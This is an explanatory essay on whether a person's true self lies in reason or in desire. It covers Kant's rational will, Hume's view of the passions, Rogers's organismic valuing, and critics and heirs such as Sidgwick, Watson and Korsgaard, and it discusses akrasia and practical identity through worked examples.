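# Is a Person's True Self Their Reason or Their Wants? Kant, Hume, Rogers and Whose Values Should Govern Action

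## What does it mean to ask which part of a person is the true self?

In philosophy and psychology, a person's true self, also called the "real self" or "deep self", is the part of their psychology that someone takes to be really them, rather than something that merely happens in them. People mostly use the idea when someone is conflicted: a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't, or a man judges that he should leave a job but wants to stay. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, located the true self in the rational will. A tradition that goes back to his Scottish contemporary David Hume locates it in a person's desires. The American psychotherapist Carl Rogers located it in the whole organism's capacity to sense what helps it grow.

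Rogers (1964), in *Toward a Modern Approach to Values*, gives a short illustration, with no name or date, of a boy who senses, perhaps not consciously, that his parents give him more love and esteem when he thinks of becoming a doctor than when he thinks of becoming an artist. He gradually adopts the values that go with being a doctor and comes to want that above all. At college he repeatedly fails chemistry, which he must pass to become a physician, and he is baffled because a guidance counsellor assures him that he has the ability. In counselling interviews he begins to see that he has, as Rogers puts it, lost touch with his own valuing. He realises that he does not value being a doctor, even though his parents do, that he likes neither chemistry nor the other steps towards medicine, and that these feelings do not make him a failure.

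Before the counselling, as far as the student could tell, he both wanted to go into medicine and thought well of it. The only evidence to the contrary was a run of failures in one subject. He therefore does not fit the usual picture of someone whose reason and wants conflict.

Everyday talk about the "real" person does little to settle which part of a person is the true self. Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, collects examples. Families say that a relative in the late stages of Alzheimer's "isn't there". Some patients say a psychiatric drug makes them feel like themselves, and others that it makes them feel like someone else. People say that drink reveals someone's true character, but when a friend behaves badly while drunk, they blame the liquor. Reis-Dennis thinks that nearly all these speakers mean a stable, enduring personality and disagree only about when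 it shows. Even if he is right, a stable personality can contain plenty of conflict. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, in *The True Self*, give the example of an addict who wants both to use drugs and to stay sober. Both desires occur within the self, yet people tend to regard one as more authentic, and the experiments the paper reviews suggest that people's own moral views affect which one they pick.

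### Four questions in one

"Which part is really me?" is hard to answer partly because it can mean at least four things: what makes someone the same person over time, which acts are a person's own, what others can praise or blame them for, and which motives have governing authority, meaning the standing to settle what the person is to do. We can set aside identity over time. The student who wanted to be a doctor and no longer does is still the same person, and no theory of the true self needs to deny this.

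In extreme cases, it is easy to tell whether an act is a person's own. In an example from Reis-Dennis, a visitor to an exhibition smashes a sculpture for fun. The act is his, but it would not be if another guest had pushed him into the sculpture or his arm had jerked in a spasm. Compulsions are harder to judge. In *Free Agency*, the American philosopher Gary Watson (1975) considers a kleptomaniac, who steals intentionally but whose desire to steal arises independently of his values. By a person's values, Watson means the principles and ends that they would say make up a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. Those values are the person's standpoint, and Watson counts the theft as unfree because it does not come from them. In *Two Conceptions of the Self*, the philosopher Adrian Piper (1985) objects that Watson has assumed the point at issue. If people have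 two independent sources of motivation, she argues, it is an open question which one they identify with, and when a desire produces a genuine action, that desire expresses the self for as long as the action lasts. In one sense both can be right, because the theft is the kleptomaniac's own act, unlike a spasm, and in stealing he also fails to do what he most values.

Blame does not reliably follow either of these senses. Reis-Dennis imagines a painstakingly polite waiter who snaps at his customers after a long day. The outburst may be a pure aberration, and the customers may still be right to resent it. He also imagines a man so nervous on a first date that he puts on a macho act and insults the woman he is with. If she learns that this was not really him, she may give him a second chance, but he still owes her an apology. Reis-Dennis grants that some rival theories can easily accommodate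 both cases, especially those that tie blame to the quality of a person's will, such as ill will or disregard. The cases therefore show that "I wasn't myself" can be true and still fail as an excuse, but not that blame has no connection to the self.

Whether a motive is truly someone's own doesn't settle whether it should have authority over what they do. Suppose a man has resented his more successful brother for thirty years. The resentment has shaped his choice of career and friends, and he would admit that it is as much a part of him as anything is. At the brother's wedding, he wants to say something cruel in his speech. The want is fully his, and the guests will rightly blame him if he acts on it, but neither fact gives him a reason to say it. Conversely, a rule about keeping promises that a grandmother drilled into someone can feel foreign all their life and still be one they should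 follow.

### Reason, judgment, desire and want

Writers on the subject use "reason" for two different capacities, which Watson explains through Hume and Plato. For Hume, reason finds out what is true and false but supplies no motives. For Plato, reason also judges what is good, and these judgments can move a person to act. Watson illustrates the difference with elementary decision theory, in which a person multiplies the value she gives each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose she rates a sunny day at the coast at 10, a wet day there at 2 and a day at home at 5. With an even chance of sun, the trip comes to (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 2) = 6, which is more than 5, so she should go. For Hume, reason does this calculation with the values already given, while for Plato, reason also works out what each outcome is worth.

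A judgment, in this debate, is a verdict about what to do, all things considered. Desire is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make herself some, feels an urge for it if she can't, enjoys the thought of it, often returns to that thought, and finds that tea seems like a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these is the desire itself. On the most widely held theory, desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Other theories identify desire with a disposition to take pleasure in the thing, its appearing good, attention being drawn towards reasons for having it, or a kind of unconscious learning driven by rewards.

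The question in the title depends on what counts as a desire. If any disposition to act is a desire, then a judgment that gets someone out of bed brings a desire with it, and reason and wants are no longer separate alternatives. Watson accepts something like this. He uses "want" for virtually any motive that can explain an intentional act, and keeps "desire" mainly for the appetites and passions. He cares about the difference between sources of wants. Two people may both want to eat, one because she is hungry and the other because he thinks he ought to be better nourished. One cannot tell the source from the words a person uses. Someone who sees no justification for staying married may still call divorce "wicked" because of an aversion that comes only from upbringing. Watson classes such an aversion with hunger and anger, as a motive that persists whatever the person judges.

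### Strength, depth and authority

A motive's strength, depth and authority are easy to confuse. Its strength is how hard it pulls the person toward acting. Its depth is how central it is to them, meaning how long it has lasted and how many of their plans and attachments depend on it. Its authority is whether it should settle what they do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), someone watching television on the couch judges that it is time to start grading papers. Their desire to keep watching is strong but probably shallow. Suppose they also love teaching. That love is deep but has little pull at this moment. The judgment that they should start grading now is weak, and it isn't deep because little else in their life depends on it, but on most views it is the one that has authority.

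The classic statement of the difference between strength and authority comes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Butler compares human nature to a civil constitution. Power that overcomes lawful authority violates the constitution, however completely it wins, and an appetite that overcomes conscience likewise violates the person's nature. Butler accepted each appetite as "a real part of our nature, but not the whole", which also includes how the parts are related. He gave the highest place to conscience, along with reasonable self-love. He believed that God had assigned conscience to us as a guide, but his distinction does not depend on that belief. Someone who puts desire or feeling in charge also needs a way to say that the strongest impulse sometimes wins when it should not.

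The short post *affect drive and evaluation* (2007) treats it as clear that sheer behavioural drive has no normative significance. Watson gives it a little, because an unsatisfied desire can make a person suffer and get in the way of their other ends. That is a reason to be rid of the desire, but a cold shower would do that as well as satisfying it would. How strongly a desire moves someone to act also differs from how strongly they feel. Holton's lecture notes, *Akrasia & Desire* (2009), mention a beauty-contest winner who said, through tears, that she had never realised how much she wanted to win. She already knew how hard she had worked, so presumably she had just found out how good winning felt.

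Watson shows that "what I most want" can mean either what I desire most strongly or what I value most. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. A person can also see no value in satisfying a lasting desire. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and contrasts him with a celibate who thinks sex is worth something but abstinence is worth more. By their own judgments, only the celibate gives up something of value by abstaining. Watson suspects that such thorough rejection of a desire is rare, since even the man who blames the devil would probably have to admit that indulgence would be pleasant. That man could also be wrong about what his desires are worth.

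### Akrasia

If the person on the couch keeps watching, that is akrasia, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgment. The word is Greek for lack of self-control, but philosophers mostly apply it to single actions rather than a character trait, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*. The encyclopedia's main entry quotes a definition from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a person does one thing intentionally, believes an alternative is open to them, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. "Better judgment" here means only a judgment about which option is better, even if that judgment is unwise.

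Socrates denied that akrasia ever happens, and so did the twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare held that anyone who fully judges that they ought to do something does it if they can. On his account, either the television watcher is psychologically unable to get up, or "I ought to be grading" means only that most people would say so. The first explanation is hard to believe, both for the television watcher and for an example from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who imagined calmly taking two segments of an ice cream cut to provide one for each diner. The second explanation fits some cases, since people do pay lip service to standards they do not accept. Rogers's student had gone further and mistaken other people's standard for his own. He is not plainly akratic either. His failures baffle him, so he is presumably not failing on purpose, and Davidson's first condition does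 not hold.

### Three answers

Kant holds that the proper self is the rational will, the capacity to act on principles that one judges valid. He defines an inclination as a habitual desire that arises from our sensible nature and not from reason. Inclinations are part of human life, but he thinks they lack the authority to settle what a person should do. In Piper's modern Kantian conception, internalised norms structure and motivate the self, and a norm of theoretical rationality ranks above the others and keeps the self unified. Her later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, adds that a Kantian conception allows from the outset for rational argument to change what people do.

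On the Humean conception, as Piper describes it, a self consists of its most central desires, plans and projects. Reason serves these by making them consistent, ranking and scheduling them, and finding efficient means to them. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a strong version of the theory of motivation that goes with this picture. On this version, action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state, and reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises.

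According to Rogers, a person's true values show in the organismic valuing process, in which the person judges by feel whether experiences maintain or develop the whole organism, and continually revises those judgments. An infant does this when it drinks milk eagerly and then spits it out once full. A mature adult also uses memory and foresight, as when someone feels that a third drink would be pleasant and also recalls how the morning after tends to go. Introjected values, which people take over from others to keep their love or approval and then mistake for their own, interfere with this process.

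"Kantian" and "Humean" can refer to traditions as well as to Kant and Hume themselves. Piper, in *Philosophy En Route to Reality*, places both traditions in Anglo-American analytic philosophy. Her Kantian self comes largely from the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which is not one of Kant's books on ethics, and she admits that she often departs from his doctrine. Her Humean self takes its notion of desire from Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim and its notion of character from Bernard Williams, all twentieth-century philosophers. An objection to either conception may therefore not apply to Kant or Hume himself.

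Rogers wrote from his experience as a therapist, said he was not writing as a scholar or philosopher, and offered his propositions as tentative hypotheses. He also distinguished the preferences people show in behaviour, and those they hold as ideas, from what is objectively preferable whether or not anyone prefers it, and he said his paper had scarcely anything to do with the last. But Kant and Butler were asking about something close to what is objectively preferable. Rogers could therefore be right about all his clients without having shown that their organismic valuing ought to govern what they do.

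## Why did Kant identify the self with the rational will?

Kant's view of the self grew out of his work on morality. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that if duty exists, it must apply to people whatever they want. He sums up duty in one rule, the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. A maxim is the rule a person acts on, such as "when I need money, I'll borrow it and promise to repay it, even if I know I can't". By the start of the book's third and final section, Kant has described the categorical imperative but has not shown that anyone has to obey it. He then argues that people do have to obey it, and uses the same argument to conclude that the rational will is a person's proper self.

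Kant's argument relies on a contrast between autonomy and heteronomy. A will is autonomous if it gives itself the law it acts on, and heteronomous if the law depends on something the person wants. Suppose a shopkeeper gives correct change because he wants his customers to come back. If he is about to sell the shop and move away, his rule gives him no reason to be honest with the last customer. Kant thinks every attempt to base morality on happiness, or on a feeling such as sympathy, has the same defect. In each case, he writes, the will does not give itself the law, but "an alien impulse gives it by means of the subject's nature". He says the same of theories that derive morality from perfection or from the will of God, because they too depend on the person already wanting something.

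"Alien" is an odd word for a person's own sympathy. Kant means that people have sympathy, as they have hunger, because nature made them that way, not because they reasoned that they should. That may be enough to show that sympathy isn't a law they gave themselves, but Kant needs a further argument to show that it isn't part of who they really are.

### The two standpoints

The argument in the last section of the *Groundwork* goes roughly as follows.

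1. A will is free only if it can bring things about without alien causes determining it.
2. Every cause works according to some law, so a free will must have a law too. It can't get one from outside and still be free, so it must be a law to itself. That means acting only on maxims that could be universal laws. A free will and a will under moral laws are therefore the same thing.
3. Some beings can act only if they think of themselves as free. The laws that would bind a free being also bind them, whether or not anyone can prove in theory that they are free.
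4. All rational beings with a will are like this. Nobody can knowingly let an outside influence settle a judgment and still regard it as a judgment of their own reason.
5. There seems to be a circle here. Perhaps people think of themselves as free only because they already think of themselves as under moral laws, in which case they can't appeal to freedom to support those laws.
6. The way out is that people can consider themselves from two standpoints. Through introspection they know themselves only as they appear, as part of the "world of sense", where desires and natural laws explain everything they do. But they also find in themselves reason, which is active and does not merely receive impressions. As reasoning beings, they have to count themselves as members of a "world of understanding".
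7. The world of understanding is the ground of the world of sense and of its laws, so the law of a person's reason has priority over their inclinations. Someone who belonged only to the world of understanding would always follow that law. Human beings belong to both worlds, so for them it takes the form of an "ought".
8. Only as a reasoning being is a person their proper self. The moral law comes from that self, so it applies to them directly, whatever their inclinations.

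Step 4 is easiest to see with a judgment about facts. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge is safe, then realises she reached this conclusion only because she wanted to go home. She can't accept that explanation and still trust the conclusion, so she has to redo the sums. Kant thinks decisions work the same way. A person deciding what to do has to regard the decision as the product of their own reasoning, even if a psychologist could have predicted it.

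In step 8, Kant uses the phrase *eigentliches Selbst*, which English translators render as "proper self" or "authentic self". He holds that a person does not answer for his inclinations or ascribe them to "his authentic self, i.e., his will". But the person does ascribe to his will "the indulgence that it would like to bear toward them" if he lets them influence his maxims at the expense of reason's laws. Kant would therefore not blame the man for his thirty years of resentment toward his brother, but he would blame him for the cruel speech. A few pages later, Kant concludes that people take an interest in the moral law because it binds them, not the other way around, and that it binds them because it comes from their own will as reasoning beings.

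Steps 4 and 7 are the most doubtful. Step 4 shows at most that people can't treat their decisions as something their desires do to them, not that they must leave their desires out of their reasoning. A woman choosing where to live can count her love of the sea as a reason to move to the coast without thinking that this love has made the decision for her. Step 7 is harder to defend. If the world of understanding is the ground of everything in the world of sense, it is the ground of a person's inclinations too, so it's unclear why only the law of reason should count as coming from the real person. Kant admits he has no acquaintance with the self behind the appearances. He also thinks no one can explain how reason moves people to act without help from desire, and Hume had denied that it could.

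Many later Kantians would like to keep the argument without the second world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes two ways to do so. One is to say that every act has a purely physical description, and that a free act also has a mental description that can't be reduced to the physical one. The other is to say that there is one world and two ways of thinking about it. A scientist explaining behaviour treats people as subject to natural causes, while someone deliberating treats themselves as free, and needn't believe that they are free in any deep metaphysical sense. If this is right, the proper self is the person in the role of deciding, not a hidden being. That is much easier to believe, but it leaves less reason to call this the *proper* self, since the one who decides is the same person who gets tired and falls in love.

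Kant also offers something closer to evidence. He claims that even the worst scoundrel, when shown examples of honesty, steadfastness and kindness, wishes he were like that and free of the inclinations that prevent it. Kant argues that the scoundrel must be hoping for greater worth as a person, because getting his wish would satisfy none of his desires, and that he believes he is that better person when he takes up the standpoint of reason. But Kant gives no actual cases, and some wrongdoers seem pleased with themselves. Even if everyone did have this wish, it might show only what people admire, not who they are.

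### What Kant thought of inclinations

In the second part of *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant writes that "natural inclinations, considered in themselves, are good", and that trying to root them out would be futile, harmful and blameworthy. A prudent person tames them instead, so that they stop clashing and fit together into the whole that people call happiness. Kant had been harsher in the *Groundwork*, where he wrote that to be entirely free of inclinations must be "the universal wish of every rational being", a sentence that seems to confirm his reputation for despising feeling. In *Religion*, he praises the Stoics for their courage but thinks they fought the wrong enemy, undisciplined inclinations, which are innocent and in plain view. He thinks the real danger is the corrupt principles that people adopt and hide behind reason.

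The two passages conflict less than they seem to. In the earlier one, Kant is asking what has absolute worth. Water is valuable as a drink only because people get thirsty, and thirst isn't something to want for its own sake. Someone can believe all that and still think thirst is innocent. But a wish to be entirely free of inclinations is hard to reconcile with the claim that removing them would be wrong. The later view is more plausible and fits better with the rest of Kant's ethics. In the *Groundwork* itself, he holds that people should further one another's happiness, and that another person's ends "must as far as possible also be my ends". Those ends come largely from inclination, so a Kantian who ignored what people wanted would be neglecting a duty.

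Kant distinguishes reason from keeping a cool head. He counts self-control and calm reflection among the qualities that can become extremely evil without a good will, and he remarks that a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him more dangerous and more abominable. According to *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, a good will is compatible with all kinds of feelings, and even with cultivating some of them to counteract temptation. It requires only that a person treat their duty to do something as a sufficient reason to do it.

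If inclinations are innocent, something else must explain why people do wrong. In the first part of his book on religion, Kant argues that an incentive can lead to a free action only if the person has taken it up into a maxim, a general rule for their conduct. Commentators call this the Incorporation Thesis. Suppose a man is furious with a colleague for showing him up in a meeting and sends her a vicious email. On Kant's account, his anger led to the email only because he adopted a maxim such as "when someone humiliates me, I get my own back", and he could have been just as angry without adopting it. Nor can the anger have caused him to adopt it, or the choice wouldn't have been free.

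The thesis also suggests an explanation of akrasia. Kant observes that people who break a duty usually still accept it as a rule but allow themselves an exception, which they see as small and forced on them by circumstances. Someone who watches television when they ought to be grading papers may still believe that teachers should return work on time, while acting on the maxim that one more episode won't hurt. This is a realistic description, but people seldom put their maxims into words, so Kant must mean that the rule is often implicit in what they do. If so, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that someone had freely acted on an inclination without a maxim.

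### Sidgwick's objection

If the proper self is the rational will, which always wills the moral law, it's not obvious who does wrong. The English moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), argued that Kant had no consistent answer because he used "freedom" in two incompatible ways without noticing.

Sidgwick uses "Rational Freedom" to mean acting under the guidance of reason, so that people are free to the extent that they act rationally. He thinks ordinary speech supports this use, since people talk of slaves to appetite or passion, but "no one was ever called a slave of reason". Neutral Freedom is the power to choose between good and evil, and a person exercises it just as much by choosing evil. It differs from the power to act without any motive, which Kant rejected. Sidgwick found that Kant relied mainly on Neutral Freedom when he discussed responsibility.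 In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), for instance, Kant claims that a thief could have refrained from stealing even though earlier events made the theft inevitable, because the thief's whole character results from his free choice outside time. But when Kant describes freedom as a kind of causality that follows unchangeable laws, he must mean Rational Freedom, since people often break the moral law.

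Sidgwick then presented Kant with a dilemma. If Kant keeps Neutral Freedom, the scoundrel expresses his selfhood in choosing a bad life as much as the saint does in choosing a good one. Natural causes govern both lives equally, and the stirring idea that people realise their true selves by obeying the moral law becomes "idle rhetoric". If Kant keeps Rational Freedom, wrongdoers do not act freely, and he loses his account of why they are responsible. Sidgwick did not think this ruined Kant's ethics as a whole, because reason might still require people to act on universal laws that they are free to disobey. But he thought Kant would have to abandon or profoundly change his talk of heteronomy.

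Kant's defenders reply by distinguishing the will that legislates from the power of choice, a distinction that is clearer in his later works. The legislating will is practical reason itself, which gives the moral law. The power of choice adopts maxims, including ones that go against the law. In his book on religion, Kant traces wrongdoing to this power. The Stoics said that people do wrong because they neglect to combat their inclinations. Kant points out that this neglect is itself wrong, and that blaming it on the inclinations would be circular. The explanation must lie in a maxim that the person freely adopted. On this view, a theft is a free act of the thief's power of choice, even though his reason condemned it.

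This answers Sidgwick about responsibility, but it doesn't defend the claim about the self. If the proper self is the legislating will, it never does anything wrong, and the thief can truthfully say that his proper self did not steal. If it is the power of choice, it is as active in the thief as in an honest man, as Sidgwick said. A Kantian can still maintain that the thief's reason has authority over his choices. But that is a claim about what he should do, and it could be true even if his greed is as much a part of him as his reason.

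In *Kant's Account of Independence as Self-Dependence*, Falduto objects that Kant leaves out much of the human being. For Kant, people become independent of their animal nature by depending entirely on reason. But they still have bodies and desires, and the proper self now rules that side of them, which has not itself become independent. Isaiah Berlin later saw this division between a ruling self and a ruled one as politically dangerous. Falduto calls Kant's kind of independence paradoxical and notes that many of Kant's early readers wanted to give more room to people's sensible nature and social world.

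### Korsgaard and the whole person

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to keep Kant's view of reason's authority while giving desires a place in the self. Her *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008) contrasts two models of the soul. On the Combat Model, which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are independent sources of motivation that struggle for control. On the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different functions. In a country, pressure for a new law may come from farmers or a newspaper campaign, but the country has acted only when its legislature passes the law. Similarly, a desire gives a person something to consider, and the person acts when they decide on it by reasoning. The action then comes from the person as a whole rather than from "some force working on or in ...". Butler used the same comparison to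 show that the strongest impulse can lack authority, while Korsgaard uses it to explain what makes a movement someone's action.

In her later book *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard calls it a prevailing misconception that Kant held the Combat Model. The Incorporation Thesis supports her, because an inclination that can lead to action only through a maxim is not a force competing with reason. The passage about the proper self supports her less well, because in it Kant has people disown their inclinations. That fits poorly with comparing the self to a state in which inclinations are most of the citizens.

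Korsgaard explains how people decide which desires to act on by starting from their ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason. According to White's *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, Korsgaard thinks this ability makes it both possible and necessary to choose between impulses. People choose by reference to their practical identities. Korsgaard defines a practical identity as "a description under which you value yourself", such as parent, teacher or friend. A teacher who feels like humiliating a rude pupil may reject the impulse because it doesn't fit the kind of teacher she values being. People are born into some identities, adopt others for good reasons, and adopt many voluntarily but for hardly any reason. They then have to make these identities fit together coherently.

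This raises Sidgwick's problem again, because if an action has to come from the whole person, someone who gives in to temptation seems not to have acted at all. Korsgaard answers that unity is an internal standard of action, meaning one that follows from what an action is. Houses are for shelter, so a house with a leaking roof is defective, but it is still a house. In the same way, wrongdoing is defective action, and it belongs to the same person whose reason condemns it. This improves on Kant's proper self, which can't do wrong. But it implies that wrongdoers are divided, and Kant's cold-blooded villain does not seem divided.

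White raises a different difficulty with the example of Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologising when she isn't in the wrong, but does it anyway the next time an argument gets tense. If her practical identity depends only on how she values herself, the apology seems no more her own act than a twitch. White thinks that is a mistake, because to some extent she still sees the world as the person she used to be, and tense situations still seem to her to call for an apology. He distinguishes a reflective practical identity, which is how someone thinks of themselves, from a phenomenological one, which shapes how the world looks to them. Samantha's two identities conflict, and White counts both as hers. This is a good reason to treat her apology as her own act, but not to think that she should have made it, so her resolution may still have the better claim to govern what she does.

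### Wicked and borrowed identities

Practical identities can be wicked. The usual example is a mafioso who values himself as a man of honour, loyal to his family and ruthless to its enemies. He feels pity for a shopkeeper who can't pay, considers the feeling, and rejects it as unworthy of him. He has stepped back from his impulse and acted on a description under which he values himself, so nothing in Korsgaard's account so far distinguishes him from the teacher.

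Korsgaard accepts that the mafioso has real obligations to his family, but she thinks he would have to give up this identity if he reflected far enough. He can ask why being a man of honour matters. If he answers that it makes him a good son, he can ask why that matters, and so on. She thinks the questions end only with an identity he can't give up, that of a human being who needs some practical identity to have reasons at all. If he values anything, he must therefore value his own humanity. Since everyone else's humanity has the same standing, he must value theirs too, and he can't do that while he terrorises shopkeepers. Korsgaard claims to find this regress argument in Kant. Kant makes a similar argument in the *Groundwork*, that each person necessarily regards their own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same ground.

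Kahn, in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, criticises the regress argument but leaves open whether some other argument from autonomy could succeed. The regress argument has at least two weak points. The mafioso needs his humanity in order to value anything, but he also needs oxygen, and it doesn't follow that he must value oxygen for its own sake. Even if he values his own humanity, he might value it because it is his. Korsgaard needs to show that this would be a mistake in reasoning and not just a vice.

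Identities absorbed from other people are a harder test. A woman whose family raised her to look after everybody might be offered a job abroad and long to take it, but reject the longing as selfish because it doesn't fit who she is. Korsgaard can't object simply that the identity came from her family, since most identities come from other people. The regress argument doesn't clearly help either. It would rule out an identity on which the woman's own life counted for nothing, because that would deny her humanity. But she may think that her life matters as much as anyone's and that caring for her family is the best thing to do with it, which is a decent belief that many people hold on reflection. The regress argument could show that the mafioso's identity is wrong, but it can't distinguish a decent identity that someone has made their own from an equally decent one that they have merely absorbed.

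### The medical student

The desire of Rogers's student to become a doctor grew out of his parents' approval, so Kant would call it an inclination. A rule to study medicine because it pleases his parents would be heteronomous and have no moral authority. But Kant would also call the dislike of chemistry that comes out in counselling an inclination. The student learns something about his inclinations when he finds out that he has disliked chemistry all along, but this doesn't turn any of them into a law.

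Morality leaves most of this decision open. Kant thinks people have a duty to develop their talents, but that duty doesn't require the student to choose medicine or forbid him to choose art. He mustn't lie to his parents about his results. Beyond that, he has to decide by prudence, trying to harmonise his inclinations into a happy life, so his distaste for the steps towards medicine matters a good deal. The proper self settles very little in a choice between two permissible careers, and Kant's advice would depend largely on what the student turned out to want.

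Korsgaard's account explains more about the student, but it has an uncomfortable implication for the period before counselling. He valued himself as a future doctor, and that identity gave him grounds to reject his reluctance to study. His repeated failures would then seem to come from a force in him that was not really his. Yet Rogers thinks the reluctance was the better guide, because the student had taken over the judgment against it from his parents.

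The same difficulty affects step 4 of Kant's argument, the claim that people who reason about what to do must regard themselves as the source of their principles. The student did regard himself that way, and he was mistaken. Kant knew that such mistakes were possible. In the book on religion, he writes that even introspection does not let people see deeply enough into their own hearts to be certain what their maxims rest on. He was thinking mainly of people who flatter themselves that their motives are pure, but the point applies equally to someone who has mistaken his parents' ambition for his own judgment. The categorical imperative can't expose that mistake, since anyone could will as a universal law that people with the ability to become doctors should do so if they choose. The student's judgment that he should go back to his chemistry rested on his parents' authority, and he could not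 have discovered this by reasoning about whether medicine was a good thing to do.

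## If the self is its desires, what is left for reason to do?

More than forty years before Kant's *Groundwork*, Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason never moves people to act without desire. He gave two arguments, both about "passions", his word for desires and emotions generally.

In one of his arguments, Hume says reason can work out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, and can learn from experience what causes what. Mathematics by itself doesn't motivate anyone to act. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to pay what he owes, and if he didn't care about the debt, knowing the total wouldn't move him to pay it. Hume thinks knowledge of causes doesn't motivate people by itself either. When people expect pleasure or pain from something, they feel drawn to it or averse to it,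 and the feeling spreads to whatever they think will cause or prevent it. A man with toothache wants the pain to stop, so when he learns that a dentist can stop it, he wants to see the dentist. His reasoning leads him from the aversion to the dentist, but it doesn't create the aversion. If he were indifferent to both toothache and dentists, it wouldn't matter to him that a dentist can cure toothache.

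Hume concludes that reason alone never produces an action, and he infers that it can't prevent one either. Reason could hold back a passion only by pushing the person in the opposite direction. But anything that can do that could also move the person to act when no passion opposes it, and Hume has just argued that reason can't. He therefore writes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

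Hume's other argument is that passions can't be true or false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion, he claims, represents nothing. Being angry, he says, no more refers to something else than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. A passion therefore can't contradict the truth, so it can't be contrary to reason. It can be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it leads the person who has it to choose means that won't work, and even then the mistake is in the judgment. Hume says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. Someone could have these preferences without being wrong about any fact, though Hume isn't recommending them.

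The argument from what reason can do works only if Hume's list of those abilities is complete. Plato and Kant thought that reason can also find out what is good, or what a person must do. If they are right, it doesn't help Hume to show that arithmetic and knowledge of causes leave people unmoved. The argument about truth could fill this gap, but it is hard to believe as Hume states it. The man who has resented his brother for thirty years resents him for doing better, so his resentment is about someone, unlike being tall.

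### Direction of fit

Modern Humeans can allow that passions are about things. *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (Copp and Sobel, 2002) describes the usual way of doing so, citing Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994), which is to say that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to lose the belief on seeing an empty shelf, while someone who wants there to be milk in the fridge still wants it and tends to form an intention to buy some. The belief and the want are about the same thing, but only the belief is false when there is no milk. A desire can therefore be about something without being true or false, which gives Hume most of what he needed.

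The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this picture. As Copp and Sobel explain, he thinks that part of desiring something is that there seems to be a reason for it, and this impression can be correct or incorrect. He also thinks that when a rational person judges that there is compelling reason to do something, that judgment is enough to explain why they do it, without a separate desire to "get the limbs in motion".

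Copp and Sobel reject most of Scanlon's theory, and elsewhere they argue against direction-of-fit accounts. They point out that even on Scanlon's view, judgments about reasons move only people with the dispositions that make them rational. But they find it plausible that in most ordinary cases these dispositions are a general condition of the person, not a desire. A Humean can still call them desires, but Kant could agree that every action needs a desire in that broad sense.

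### Calm passions

If reason can't oppose a passion, Hume has to explain why people so often feel that it does. Suppose a teenager crashes his mother's car. She is furious and wants to throw him out, but she thinks it over, says nothing and makes him dinner. Most people would say that her reason overcame her anger, but Hume would say that her kindness to her child did. He distinguishes violent passions, which people feel as turmoil, from calm ones, which cause so little emotion that people know them mainly by their effects. Calm passions can include benevolence, resentment, love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good. Because reasoning also causes little emotion, people mistake calm passions for reason. Hume thinks that people show what they call strength of mind when their calm passions prevail over violent ones, and that nobody has it all the time.

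A calm passion need not be weak. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, the next section of the *Treatise*, Hume observes that a passion stops causing agitation once it has become a settled principle of action, because by then everything else gives way to it. He adds that the same good causes a violent passion when it is close and a calm one when it is remote. The teacher on the couch is seconds away from the next episode but days away from the good of having graded the papers. If she keeps watching, a violent passion has outweighed a calm one, and Hume can describe her akrasia without saying that reason was defeated.

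Hume explains why a calm passion would feel like reason, but his explanation depends on the earlier arguments. A Kantian would expect the mother to feel exactly the same if reason had stopped her, so she can't tell by introspection who is right. The explanation does undermine one common argument against Hume, that everyone knows from experience what it's like for reason to defeat desire. It also means that the Combat Model, which Korsgaard attributes to Hume, fits him only if all the combatants are passions.

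Hume calls strength of mind a virtue, which suggests that he would rank calm passions above violent ones. But calmness is a poor guide to what someone should do. Hume includes resentment among the calm passions, and a man who has resented his brother for thirty years may do so calmly.

### Hume on the self

None of this identifies the self with its desires, and Hume did not do so. In *Of personal identity*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, he writes that when he looks into himself he always finds some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred, and never a self that has them. As far as he can tell, people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions", and the lasting identity they attribute to themselves is a fiction. He compares the soul to a republic, which can change its members, laws and even constitution and still be the same republic. A person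 can likewise change in character and remain the same person. Butler and Korsgaard also compared a person to a state, but they did so to explain which part is in charge. Hume used the comparison to explain how cause and effect connect the parts over time.

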